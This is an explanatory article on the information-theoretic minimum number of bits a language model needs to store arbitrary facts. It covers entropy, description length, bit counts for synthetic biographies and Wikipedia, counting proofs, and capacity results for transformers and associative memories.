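# Information-theoretic limits on compressing the facts stored in language models

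## Background: facts, bits and parameters

A language model has to store millions of facts, such as the capital of France, the year a particular bridge opened, and the birthdate of a minor novelist. The space they take up depends partly on engineering, since some designs may waste less than others. But information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how much space a message needs, sets a minimum. No architecture or description can get below that minimum for facts that don't follow from anything else the model stores.

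So that facts can be counted, a fact here means a triple of entity, attribute and value, such as (France, capital, Paris). Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, use the same form, as in (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A fact is arbitrary if nobody could work out its value from other facts or from a general rule, and structured if somebody could, wholly or in part. Allen-Zhu and Li train their models on invented biographies that contain both kinds. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer are drawn at random. The city where the person works is the city of the employer's headquarters, so anyone who has the employer and a list of headquarters can work it out. The list of 263 employers still takes up space, but only once, however many people the set contains.

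### What a model is made of

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this through many multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters. They start out random. Training repeatedly gives the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter to make the right token slightly more probable. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (a different Li from Allen-Zhu's co-author), used openly released models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

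A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. This size alone does not determine how many facts the model can hold, partly because it uses the same parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions. A model's storage capacity is the most bits of information about its training data that it can hold, usually given per parameter. Experiments have measured it at a few bits per parameter.

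Nearly every current language model is a transformer, whose three main parts are an embedding table, attention layers and feed-forward layers. The embedding table holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by replacing each token of the input text with its list. The length of these lists is the model's width.

Attention layers then move information between positions in the text. The model makes its prediction at the word "is", where the numbers must reflect both "capital" and "France", so attention copies the relevant information from those earlier words. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes the result as a short-term memory of the current text, which the program discards at the end of the run.

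Feed-forward layers process each position separately. Each layer has two grids of parameters, K and V, which are often interpreted as a memory of keys and values. In the notation of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), slightly simplified, the layer's output is φ(x·K)·V, where x is the incoming list of numbers. The layer first compares x with the keys, which are patterns stored in K. There are typically four times as many keys as numbers in x. The function φ then turns each comparison into a strength, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. V holds a list of numbers, called a value, for each key, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to the strengths. In the example, a match on "capital" together with "France" would add numbers that favour "Paris". After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities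 for the next token, in many designs by comparing it with the embedding table again.

This picture is simplified, since unrelated facts may well share keys, but it explains why researchers often look for facts in the feed-forward layers. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) similarly proposes that attention delivers information about the text and the feed-forward layers hold the memories. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) places some stored knowledge in the attention layers as well.

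The floor applies to the total number of bits, wherever they are stored, so it does not depend on who is right about this. It does matter which parameters an experimenter counts. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and a width of 768, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its embedding table has about 39 million parameters. The attention and feed-forward layers add about 85 million, roughly two-thirds of them in the feed-forward part. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, report the embedding table separately from everything else. In their experiments every entity has its own row in the table, so the table grows with the number of facts, and a figure that leaves it out covers only part of the parameters that store them.

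### Bit, entropy and description length

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by counting possibilities. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails in a coin toss. Two coins have four joint outcomes and take two bits, three coins have eight and take three, and n equally likely options take log₂ n bits. Shannon preferred the logarithm to the raw count partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one, even though the number of possible states for the pair is the square of the number for a single card.

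The outcome of rolling a fair six-sided die carries log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of information. A fixed-length label for one roll needs 3 binary digits, but labeling several rolls together can bring the average closer to 2.58. For example, three rolls have 216 joint outcomes, which can be labeled with 8 binary digits, whereas labeling each roll separately takes 9.

The fair die is also the most expensive kind of die to record. Suppose that a loaded one shows six half the time and each of the other faces one time in ten. Whoever keeps the record can give six a short label and the rest longer ones, and the average length drops. Entropy is this average: the number of bits needed, per value, to record values drawn from a known distribution. An outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, and the entropy weights each cost by how often it arises:

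H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

For the loaded die, a six carries 1 bit of information, every other face carries 3.32 bits, and the average is 2.16 bits. Shannon showed that entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely and zero when only one is possible.

Recording one fact can also lower the entropy of another. Opposite faces of an ordinary die add up to seven, so once the top face is recorded, the bottom face takes no more bits to store. Shannon proved that, in general, knowing one quantity never raises the uncertainty about another on average, and lowers it unless the two are independent. The working city in the invented biographies is another example.

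Entropy is a property of a process that produces values, whereas the description length of a particular body of data is the number of bits in a complete description from which somebody could rebuild it. If all seven days are equally likely, a list of the weekdays on which 1,000 people were born needs log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits per entry, about 2,800 bits in total. A list of the weekdays of 1,000 consecutive dates has just as many entries, but "start on a Thursday and count forward 1,000 days" rebuilds it exactly. The list of birth weekdays also has a shorter description if the reader already has the full birthdates, because a calendar rule turns a date into a weekday.

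When a rule is used to compress data, the total length of the description must include the rule itself. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes this total as L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the rule and L(D|H) is the length of the data for a reader who has the rule. The second term is often the length of a list of exceptions, so a short rule with thousands of exceptions may save nothing over a plain list of the data. The total also depends on the language of the description, but for any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a fixed amount, which does not grow with the data.

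### Multiplication tables and telephone directories

A multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but a program of two or three lines can print all of them. We can store the program instead of the table, and doubling the table's range barely lengthens the program.

If a town has 5,000 telephone subscribers and assigns their seven-digit numbers at random, then, given the names, each number takes log₂ 10,000,000, or about 23 bits, to store. All 5,000 take about 116,000 bits. The town's telephone directory is a lookup table, which lists the answer to each question separately, with no rule connecting the answers. Each new subscriber adds about 23 bits, because the existing numbers don't help predict the new one.

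Real directories have a little structure. If every number in the town begins with the same three digits, the directory can list those digits once, and each subscriber then needs only about 13 bits. This is a large reduction, but the remaining four digits are as arbitrary as before.

Grünwald makes the same contrast with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that repeats 0001 throughout can be generated by a one-line program. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. A string with about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern falls in between, at roughly 7,200 bits by the entropy formula. The digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program computes them, so looking random is weak evidence that data is arbitrary.

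Li applies the distinction to what models learn. Li compares parsing a sentence or carrying out a chain of reasoning to multiplying, because a better method can do the same work with fewer parameters. By contrast, the fact that USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest at Li's old university, began in 2014 is like an entry in a directory, which the model either stores or lacks. The division is less clear in trained networks, where the same parameters may serve both purposes. The proof that no rule, however ingenious, can replace an arbitrary directory rests on counting the possible directories.

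### Three things called compression

"Compressing a model's knowledge" can refer to quite different operations, and an argument about one may not hold for another.

The most common compression method in practice is quantization, which keeps every parameter but stores it in fewer bits after training. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 7 at 8 bits, and 3.5 at 4 bits. The rounding can damage the stored facts. If they survive intact, the saving came from unused capacity in the parameters, and the facts themselves contain as much information as before. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a parameter stored in 8 bits cannot hold more than 8 bits of knowledge.

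A developer can also try to store the same facts in a model with fewer parameters by using a better architecture, better data or longer training. Small recent models often match large older ones on tests of reasoning, but measurements are needed to tell whether the number of parameters required to store facts has fallen at the same rate. If an older model used its parameters inefficiently, a newer model can store the same facts in fewer parameters, down to the minimum size that can hold them.

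Finally, a researcher may want to describe what the model does in fewer words or symbols, in English, equations or code. The relevant measure is then the length of the description rather than the size of the file, since a network stored at 4 bits per parameter is no easier to understand than the same network at 16. A complete description must let its reader reconstruct the model's answers, so where those answers are arbitrary facts, it must either include them or point to a source that does.

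Later sections take up quantization, smaller models and short descriptions in that order.

### Who needs to know

Commercial developers often keep their parameter counts secret. Outsiders usually estimate them from the price and speed of the service, which also depend on its hardware and software. Li proposes calculating a minimum count from the model's knowledge instead, which doesn't require access to its parameters. If a model can answer questions worth a certain number of bits, its parameter count must be at least that number divided by the number of bits each parameter can store.

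Measuring facts and model capacity in bits also helps researchers study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact. One possible cause is that the model never had room for the true statement. When Li asked about Hackergame in May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified the contest but made up names for its challenges. We can't tell from this case alone whether the model lacked room for the real names or had too few exposures to them, where an exposure is one appearance of a fact during training. To distinguish these causes, researchers need to know how many bits the facts require and how many the model can hold.

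The floor also matters for attempts to explain a whole network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's parameters compute, and some hope eventually to replace billions of opaque numbers with an account that a person could read and check. How short that account could be depends on how much of the network's content follows from a short rule, like a multiplication table, and how much has to be listed entry by entry, like a directory.

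## Counting the bits in a set of facts

The number of bits in a set of facts is the total needed to record the value of each attribute, which entities exist, and the lists from which the values come. If an attribute's possible values are all equally likely, recording one takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. If some values are more likely than others, the average is the entropy, which is lower. Different totals for the same facts usually come from different assumptions about what the reader of the description already has.

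### One million invented people

The biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li make a good first case, because the researchers chose every list and every probability themselves. For each person, a program picks six things at random, independently of one another:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
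| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| All six | | 47.59 |

Since the picks are independent, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add up. The bits also add up within the birthdate, where the month takes 3.6 bits, the day 4.8 and the year 7.6. (Every month in this data has 28 days. A real calendar has about 73,000 dates in 200 years, which would require 16.2 bits.) Splitting the date also allows partial credit. In a 2025 follow-up that reused the biographies, Allen-Zhu credited a model with some of the bits if it recalled the year but not the full date. The table omits the city where a person works because the employer determines it.

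All the choices here are uniform, so the number of bits for each is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. Real students concentrate in a few subjects. Suppose ten of the 100 majors took half of the students, split evenly, and the other ninety evenly shared the rest. Recording a student's major would take one bit for the group, then 3.32 bits for a popular major or 6.49 for an unpopular one. The average is 5.91 bits instead of 6.64, which saves about 740,000 bits over a million people.

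Each person has a three-part name, like Anya Briar Forger, from a pool of 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million. Storing the names of a million people only requires recording which million of the 160 million names belong to the set. Allen-Zhu and Li approximate this as log₂(160,000,000 / 1,000,000), or about 7.3 bits per name. Picking each name separately from the pool would take 27.3 bits per name, because the resulting list would also record the order of the names, which isn't a fact about anybody.

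The figure of 7.3 bits also follows from the odds of guessing a particular member's name. Someone who knows only the pool has one chance in 160 million, and someone who has memorized the whole set has one chance in a million. These odds correspond to 27.3 and 19.9 bits of uncertainty, which differ by 7.3 bits before rounding. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the biographies, notes that even a model that has memorized everyone cannot predict with certainty which of the equally likely names will come next.

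Each person takes 47.6 bits for the attributes and 7.3 for the name, so a million people take about 55 million bits, or just under 7 megabytes. An exact count of the possible sets of names gives 8.8 bits per name, which raises the total by less than 3 percent, to 56.4 million. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate how much a model has stored with the simpler formula that gives 7.3 bits, so 55 million is the figure to compare with their measurements.

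### The three-term formula

Allen-Zhu and Li's general formula covers a second, more adjustable data set, in which people have ID codes instead of universities and employers. In its approximate form, the number of bits is

N·log₂(N₀/N) + N·K·C·log₂ D + K·D·log₂(Tᴸ/D)

The first term is the number of bits needed to store the names of N people, drawn from N₀ possible names. The second is the number of bits needed to store the values. Each person has K attributes, each value consists of C chunks (a date, for example, has three), and each chunk comes from a list of D options. This is the same calculation as in the table, except that all the lists have the same length.

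The third term is the number of bits needed to specify the lists themselves. Each entry is a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size T, so each list is a choice of D strings from Tᴸ possible ones. The number of people doesn't appear in this term because each list is stored only once.

The second term is usually by far the largest, but Allen-Zhu and Li found settings in which the names or the lists made up a considerable share. They tried lists of up to 10,000 entries, entries of up to 50 tokens and vocabularies of up to 40,000 tokens. With all three at their maximum, the list for a single attribute would take about 7.5 million bits, not counting the bits needed to assign its values to people.

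The bit count for the biographies omits the third term, which amounts to assuming that the model does not have to store the lists of cities, universities, majors and employers. Those lists have 863 entries altogether. If each entry takes around 100 bits to spell out, they would add 86,000 bits, less than 0.2 percent of the total for a million people. For the smallest set in the experiments, which has 10,000 people, they would add about 14 percent.

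### Founding years and capitals

To count the bits in a real fact, we have to decide which values are possible. Li narrows the year an institution was founded to a plausible era, say 1500 to 2025. That leaves about 500 options, so about 9 bits are enough to identify one. A computer might store the year as a 32-bit number, but the other 23 bits would only rule out implausible years.

The nine-bit figure holds only if every year in the range is equally likely, but more surviving institutions surely date from the last 150 years than from the sixteenth century. If four in five do, the entropy is about 8.2 bits. Even a skew this strong saves less than one bit, because most of the bits are needed to specify the exact year within the likely period.

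Capitals work differently, since no two countries share one. Suppose the reader has a list of 195 countries and a list of their 195 capitals, and lacks only the pairing. The first country has 195 possible capitals, the next has 194, and the last has only one, so it needs no bits. This gives 195 × 194 × … × 1 = 195! possible pairings, and log₂ 195! is about 1,207 bits, or 6.2 per country. Treating each country as a separate choice among 195 capitals would give 7.6 bits per country.

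Capitals take few bits to encode mainly because the reader already has a list of them. With a list of 10,000 of the world's cities that doesn't indicate which are capitals, the reader would need 13.3 bits per country. With no list, the reader would need every name spelled out. Because capitals tend to be large cities, a reader who knows the populations could need fewer bits, though how many fewer is a separate question. The number of bits in (France, capital, Paris) therefore depends on what the reader starts with.

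### What the reader already has

For a language model, the reader is everything that turns the parameters into answers: the architecture, the program that runs it and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. The parameters don't have to store any information built into these. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that one could write a fixed set of facts into the architecture, and a model with no trainable parameters could then answer every question. They therefore count bits for facts drawn at random after the architecture has been settled. For real facts too, a bit count is a lower bound on the size of the parameters only if the answers aren't stored elsewhere in the reader.

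Whether to count the bits needed for names depends on what the model has to do. If a questioner always supplies the name of a person in the set and asks for the birthdate, the model can treat the name as given, and the million biographies take 47.6 million bits. But a system that stores only those bits could give a birthdate for any name, including the names of people who don't exist. If it also has to produce the names, or tell names in the set from other names, it needs to store who is in the set. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, frame the whole problem of factual knowledge this way, with the known facts as a small set inside a much larger universe of plausible statements.

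The number of bits needed per name falls as the set grows. It is about 14 in a set of 10,000 people, 7.3 at a million, and 3 at 20 million, Allen-Zhu and Li's largest set, where one in eight possible names is in use. The facts about all 20 million people take about a billion bits in total, slightly fewer per person than in the set of a million.

For the same reasons, the number of bits in a "person" varies from one data set to another. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) also uses fictional people with six attributes and adds up logarithms, but gets 33.39 bits per person. Its birthdates have a day and a month but no year, which accounts for 7.6 bits of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure if the year would have come from the same 200 options. It also has no pronoun, which accounts for one more bit. The remaining 5.6 bits must come from shorter lists. Leaving names aside,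 a model that had memorized a million of these people would have stored 30 percent less information than one that had memorized a million of Allen-Zhu and Li's.

### Counting the wrong thing

The most common mistake is to count the bits in the text instead of the bits in the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography of Anya Briar Forger has 54 words and 333 characters. At 8 bits per character, that's about 2,700 bits, but the facts about her take only 55. One sentence says that she "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A reader who knows the format learns from it only which of 300 universities she went to, which takes 8.2 bits however long the university's name is.

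Counting tokens fails in the same way. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token could carry up to 15.6 bits, so a university with a four-token name would seem to need 62 bits. The year 1996, which is one token in GPT-2's tokenizer, would seem to need a quarter as many, although the two need about the same number.

The size of a text doesn't measure the facts in it, because rewording can add text without adding facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had another language model, LLaMA2, write each biography 40 times in different words. For a million people this produced 22 gigabytes of text, which they describe as comparable to the size of Wikipedia. That is 176 billion bits, about 3,200 times as much as the facts they started from. LLaMA2 added some irrelevant details, but all 40 versions of a person's biography contain the same birthdate.

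Counting facts without weighting them by their information content is a milder version of the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of 10 million real companies with 22 fields each, and measured capacity as the number of triples a model could reproduce. By this measure, a company's type (often just "Co., Ltd.") counts as much as its registration number. The number of triples is a sensible measure for comparing models on the same table. Converting it to bits requires knowing how many values each field takes and how unevenly they occur, both of which have to be estimated for real data.

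Other mistakes also distort the total. Counting 8 bits for each person's working city overstates the total for the million biographies by 8 million bits, because the city adds no new information. Counting 27.3 bits for every name overstates it by about 20 million bits, while leaving names out altogether understates it by 13 percent.

### How many bits are in Wikipedia?

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. They expect a model with 7 billion parameters to be able to store 14 billion bits, so if they are right, a fairly small model could hold all of that knowledge.

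The estimate starts with a word count. English Wikipedia had 4.5 billion words in February 2024. The textbook count is based on the catalogs of three large publishers, which listed fewer than 2,100 titles at Pearson, 69,000 at Wiley and 24,000 at McGraw Hill. The sum was rounded up to 100,000 books, which makes 16 billion words at an assumed 160,000 words per book. This leaves room for only about 5,000 titles from all other publishers, but the Wiley figure may count books several times, and Wiley itself advertises 21,000 online books. The combined total of 20.5 billion words for Wikipedia and textbooks is a rough but not unreasonable ceiling.

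The step from words to bits is much weaker. Allen-Zhu and Li write that they "believe" these words contain fewer than 14 billion bits, or 0.68 bits per word, but they give no calculation.

Their own biographies provide one check. Anya's uses 54 words to convey 55 bits, or about one bit per word, and it contains only arbitrary facts and padding. Textbooks use most of their words for explanation, and often repeat what other textbooks explain, so two-thirds of that density seems high for them. However, an encyclopedia can be terser than the biographies, for example by putting a person's dates of birth and death in brackets after the name.

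Counting statements gives another check on the estimate. In *Dense X Retrieval*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to split a 2021 copy of English Wikipedia into propositions, meaning self-contained statements that can't be split further. They got 257 million propositions, about one for every 9.4 words of the original. At that rate, 20.5 billion words contain about 2.2 billion propositions, so the estimate works out to an average of 6.4 bits per proposition.

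That is about as many bits as it takes to pick a capital from a known list, and well short of what a founding year or a birthdate takes. Many propositions repeat others or follow from them. If every proposition instead added as much new information as a founding year, the total would be nearly 20 billion bits and the estimate would be wrong. At 9 bits per new proposition, the estimate holds if no more than about 70 percent of propositions are new. At 16 bits, the limit is 40 percent. Nobody seems to have measured the share, though Allen-Zhu and Li mention that many of McGraw Hill's school textbooks are versions of the same book for different US states.

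A capacity of 14 billion bits is more likely to be enough for Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words would contain around 480 million propositions, allowing 29 bits for each, which is more than enough for a birthdate and a founding year. Whether the claim holds for Wikipedia and the textbooks combined depends almost entirely on how much the textbooks overlap.

It would be a mistake to extend the estimate to public facts in general. Lu and colleagues put the number of triples in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, at about 15 billion. It's unclear how many of these are distinct facts, since a database can spread one fact over several triples. But if each triple added even one new bit on average, Wikidata would contain more than 14 billion bits.

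## Why arbitrary facts cannot be replaced by a short rule

The totals in the previous section assume that each arbitrary fact has its own stored value. A short program can replace a multiplication table, but no short formula, even one discovered by a network, can replace a list of random birthdates. A counting argument is enough to prove this.

### More tables than states

Suppose two people were each born in one of three towns. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible tables of their birthplaces. A store of 3 bits has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, so any scheme for storing the tables must assign the same state to at least two of them. A reader who finds that state gives the same answers whichever of the two tables is true. The tables differ for at least one person, so the reader gets that person's town wrong in at least one of the two cases.

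The same argument works at any size. A store with B bits has at most 2ᴮ states, and N independent facts with K possible answers each allow Kᴺ tables. If the reader is to answer every question correctly whichever table is true, each table needs a state of its own. So 2ᴮ must be at least Kᴺ, and taking logarithms gives

B ≥ N·log₂ K

*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) starts from the same count. With ten possible answers, each fact takes 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. This figure favors the learner, because the memory has to hold only the answers, not the questions. The paper also lets the learner use random numbers when writing to and reading from the memory, but this doesn't reduce the number of bits needed, because random numbers chosen independently of the facts carry no information about them.

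The proof holds whatever the store is made of and however the reader works. It puts no limit on the reader's computation, so extra layers don't help. Spreading every fact over all of the store's bits, as neural networks may well do, doesn't change the number of states. However, the proof assumes perfect recall, and a model that is allowed some mistakes can use fewer bits.

### Turning the list into a formula

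For 100 birthdates drawn at random from Allen-Zhu and Li's 67,200 dates, the minimum is 100 × log₂ 67,200, or about 1,604 bits. There is nevertheless a formula that reproduces any such list exactly. Number the people from 1 to 100 and the dates from 0 to 67,199. Then some polynomial

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₉₉x⁹⁹

gives the date of person x, provided that we divide each result by 67,211 and keep only the remainder. (The method needs a prime number, and 67,211 is the first one above 67,200.)

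Using this one-line formula requires its 100 coefficients, a₀ to a₉₉, each a whole number between 0 and 67,210. Together they take 100 × log₂ 67,211 bits, which is again about 1,604. Rewriting the list as a formula therefore moves the facts into the coefficients without reducing the number of bits needed to store them.

The counting proof also applies to every rule with adjustable parameters. If the parameters take up B bits, they have at most 2ᴮ settings, and each setting produces one table, so the rule can store at most B bits. A polynomial with ten coefficients can produce about 10⁴⁸ lists of birthdates, but there are at least 10⁴⁸² possible lists.

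Another trick is to search for a starting number, called a seed, that a random-number generator will expand into the right 100 dates. Seeds of up to 1,000 bits can produce at most about 2¹⁰⁰¹ lists, a tiny fraction of the total. The search would have to extend to seeds of around 1,604 bits to have a fair chance of finding a given list, and the seed would then have to be stored. In a language model, the architecture corresponds to the one-line formula, and the trained parameters correspond to the coefficients or the seed.

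### How rare the exceptions are

So far, the store has had to work for any possible table. But a particular table might have a short description. For example, if all 100 people on a list share a birthdate, that date and the word "everyone" describe the whole table.

Very few tables have short descriptions, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. The full list takes H = N·log₂ K bits. A store that is s bits smaller has at most 2ᴴ⁻ˢ states, so it can represent at most one in every 2ˢ possible tables. This is true of any description language, as long as it is chosen before anyone sees the table.

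Saving 20 bits on the 100 birthdates leaves 1,583 whole bits, which is enough for only about one possible list in 1.6 million. (If shorter strings also count as descriptions, and recording where a string ends takes no extra bits, the share doubles to about one in 800,000.) Yet 20 bits is little more than a single birthdate takes. Only about one list in 10⁴⁸ can be shortened by a tenth, or 160 bits.

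Larger collections are even less likely to have a short description. The attributes of a million invented people take about 47.6 million bits, so saving 1 percent means saving 476,000 bits. The odds against that are N to 1, where N has more than 143,000 digits.

### A table that only looks arbitrary

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers between 0 and 112, then subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, each with 113 possible values. If the entries were arbitrary facts, storing them would take 12,769 × log₂ 113, or about 87,000 bits.

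Because a + b equals b + a, the list needs only 6,441 entries, which take up about 44,000 bits. The rule itself can replace the whole list, and in many programming languages it is the nine characters (a+b)%113, which take up 72 bits as text.

This is consistent with the counting proof, because addition is one of the few tables with a short description among the 113¹²⁷⁶⁹ possible tables of the same size. N·log₂ K is therefore a minimum only for facts whose values are independent and equally likely. For any other table, it is the length of the plain list, and the true minimum may be far lower.

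Someone who has seen a few rows of the addition table can fill in the rest because the entries follow a rule. The 100 birthdates are random, so knowing 99 of them doesn't improve the one in 67,200 chance of guessing the last.

### The bound for a trained model

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of the limit for language models. They write W for the set of all possible parameter settings, so log₂|W| is the size of the parameters in bits. If the names are given and each of N facts has one of T equally likely values, their limit is the same as the one above, and log₂|W| must be at least N·log₂ T.

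Their synthetic data is harder to handle, because the model must also learn which people exist and which values are on each list. They consider a model that produces every name in the set with equal probability and never gets a value wrong. For such a model they prove that

log₂|W| ≥ N·log₂((N₀−N)/N) + N·K·C·log₂ D + K·D·log₂((Tᴸ−D)/D) − o(K·D)

The letters mean the same as in the three-term formula for counting bits, so K now stands for the number of attributes and T for the vocabulary size. The last term is a correction that becomes negligible relative to K·D as the data grows.

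Apart from that correction, the bound differs from the bit count only in replacing N₀ with N₀−N and Tᴸ with Tᴸ−D. For a million names out of 160 million, the first change lowers the result by about 9,000 bits, compared with about 55 million for all the facts. The minimum is therefore almost exactly the length of a well-made list, so a better architecture could not store the facts in significantly fewer bits.

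The inequality holds on average over data sets drawn at random after the architecture is fixed. If the designer knows in advance that the model only has to handle a single data set, they can build the answers into the architecture, and the store needs zero bits.

An architecture could in principle have real facts built into it, since today's architectures are newer than most of the facts people ask about. But those facts would take up space in the architecture's code, and the code and the parameters together form one description of the table. Suppose the code takes up 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Even if every bit of it recorded facts about the million invented people, the code would hold only 0.2 percent of the total, and the parameters would still have to store the rest.

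### Undiscovered rules in real data

Real birthdates and the opening years of bridges may follow some regularity that no one has noticed, since they were not drawn from a known probability distribution.

This objection is correct as far as it goes, because no proof can rule out such a regularity in a large table. Suppose a reliable proof system could show that some particular table has no description shorter than a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that reaches such a conclusion, and print the table it describes. That program might take only a few thousand bits, and it would itself be a description of the table, so the system would have proved something false.

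For a similar reason, no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every table. Running all the short programs to see what they print doesn't work, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell those from the ones that are merely slow.

Finding a short rule that generates a table proves that the table is compressible, but such a rule may exist even if nobody has found it. For example, a good cipher can expand a 128-bit key into thousands of dates that look random to anyone without the key.

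The case for calling real facts arbitrary rests on evidence rather than proof. One kind of evidence is how the values came about. The year a bridge opened depended on budgets, elections, floods and strikes, so a short formula is unlikely to capture it. Another is whether anyone can predict values they haven't seen. The evidence is much stronger for invented biographies, because the researchers know that a program drew the values at random and can calculate how unlikely those values are to fit a short rule by chance. Wang and colleagues present random facts as a null model, a baseline with no shortcuts, and don't claim that real knowledge is random.

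A rule also has to be found before it can save any space. If real birthdates follow a pattern that neither people nor training procedures can discover, every model still has to store the dates one by one.

### Few parameters with many digits

The limit is measured in bits, but people usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters. If a parameter could have unlimited precision, a single one could store all the facts. For example, we can write each of the 100 birthdates as a five-digit number from 00000 to 67199 and put them one after another behind a decimal point. This gives one number with 500 decimal places that contains the whole list.

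That number takes more than 1,600 bits to store, so it does not avoid the storage limit. Parameters in real models use far fewer bits. A 16-bit parameter has 65,536 possible settings, too few to specify even one birthdate out of 67,200 possibilities.

A more serious form of the objection rests on a theorem in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024). The theorem shows that a transformer can memorize the answers to N different inputs with roughly √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million facts, that suggests thousands of parameters instead of a million. Basareh and colleagues describe this as much better than the linear growth found in other experiments.

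The construction, which extends earlier work on feed-forward networks, stores the facts in the digits of very long parameters. The first layers turn each input into a single number, and the numbers for different inputs are at least 2 apart. The construction sorts the inputs by this number into groups and gives each group two of the long parameters. One contains the group's answers, written end to end, and the other contains the inputs' identifying numbers in the same order. The middle layers pick out the two parameters for the input's group. The last layers unpack them piece by piece, compare each identifier with the input, and output the answer for the one that matches.

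For a million birthdates, the recipe gives about 4,500 groups of 224 people. One parameter must store all 224 birthdates in a group, which takes about 3,600 bits. Together, the 4,500 parameters take about 16 million bits, which is the amount the counting proof requires. The identifiers take up even more, at least 45 bits each.

Kajitsuka and Sato calculate that their model, which has about √N parameters of about √N bits each, uses about N bits in total. There are 2ᴺ possible tables of N yes-or-no answers, so a model that can store any one of them needs at least N bits, apart from logarithmic factors.

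They also show how the requirements change when each parameter has fewer bits. For a million yes-or-no facts, and again leaving out logarithmic factors, the trade-off looks like this:

| Bits in each parameter | Parameters needed | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 32 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million |

Any real model stores its parameters at a fixed precision, so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, up to those factors.

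Reading such long parameters is also slow. By the formula in the proof, storing a million birthdates would take more than 40,000 very narrow layers, whereas GPT-2 small has 12. A single parameter of unlimited precision would not be enough for a standard network either. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that such a network needs on the order of √N parameters, however many digits each one has, because it needs further parameters to extract what the digits contain.

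Theorems about memorization often don't account for the precision of the parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato note that the earlier papers they compare on single-layer transformers all either assume unlimited precision or don't consider how many bits a parameter needs. We can't compare a parameter count from such a theorem with the size of a real model until we know how many bits each parameter needs.

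### Many parameters with few digits

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study a design that is closer to how real models might store facts. An associative memory stores pairs, so that presenting one member of a pair brings back the other. In the simplest version, every question x and every possible answer gets a random direction in a space with d dimensions, written as a list of d numbers. The memory is a single grid W of d × d parameters:

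W = Σ u·eᵀ

Here e is the direction of a question, u is the direction of its answer, and the sum runs over all the facts. Each fact adds its own pattern to the same d² parameters, so every parameter holds a little of every fact.

To look up a fact, the program multiplies W by the direction of the question and picks the answer whose direction best matches the result. The right answer scores about 1, but the other facts add noise because random directions are nearly, not exactly, perpendicular. Each of them typically changes a score by about 1/d, up or down at random, so N facts together change it by about √N/d. With d = 1,000, the grid has a million parameters. Storing 10,000 facts creates noise of about 0.1, which is small enough for the program to identify the right answer, but storing a million raises the noise to about 1, as large as the right answer's score, and the program can no longer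 identify it reliably.

The noise depends on √N/d, so N can grow almost as fast as d², the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove this up to logarithmic factors. Exactly perpendicular directions would remove the noise, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them, so the memory would hold only d facts.

The simple grid works only if every question has a different answer, which is true of capitals but not of birthdates. A feed-forward layer with keys and values does not have this restriction, and its capacity also grows nearly in proportion to its number of parameters.

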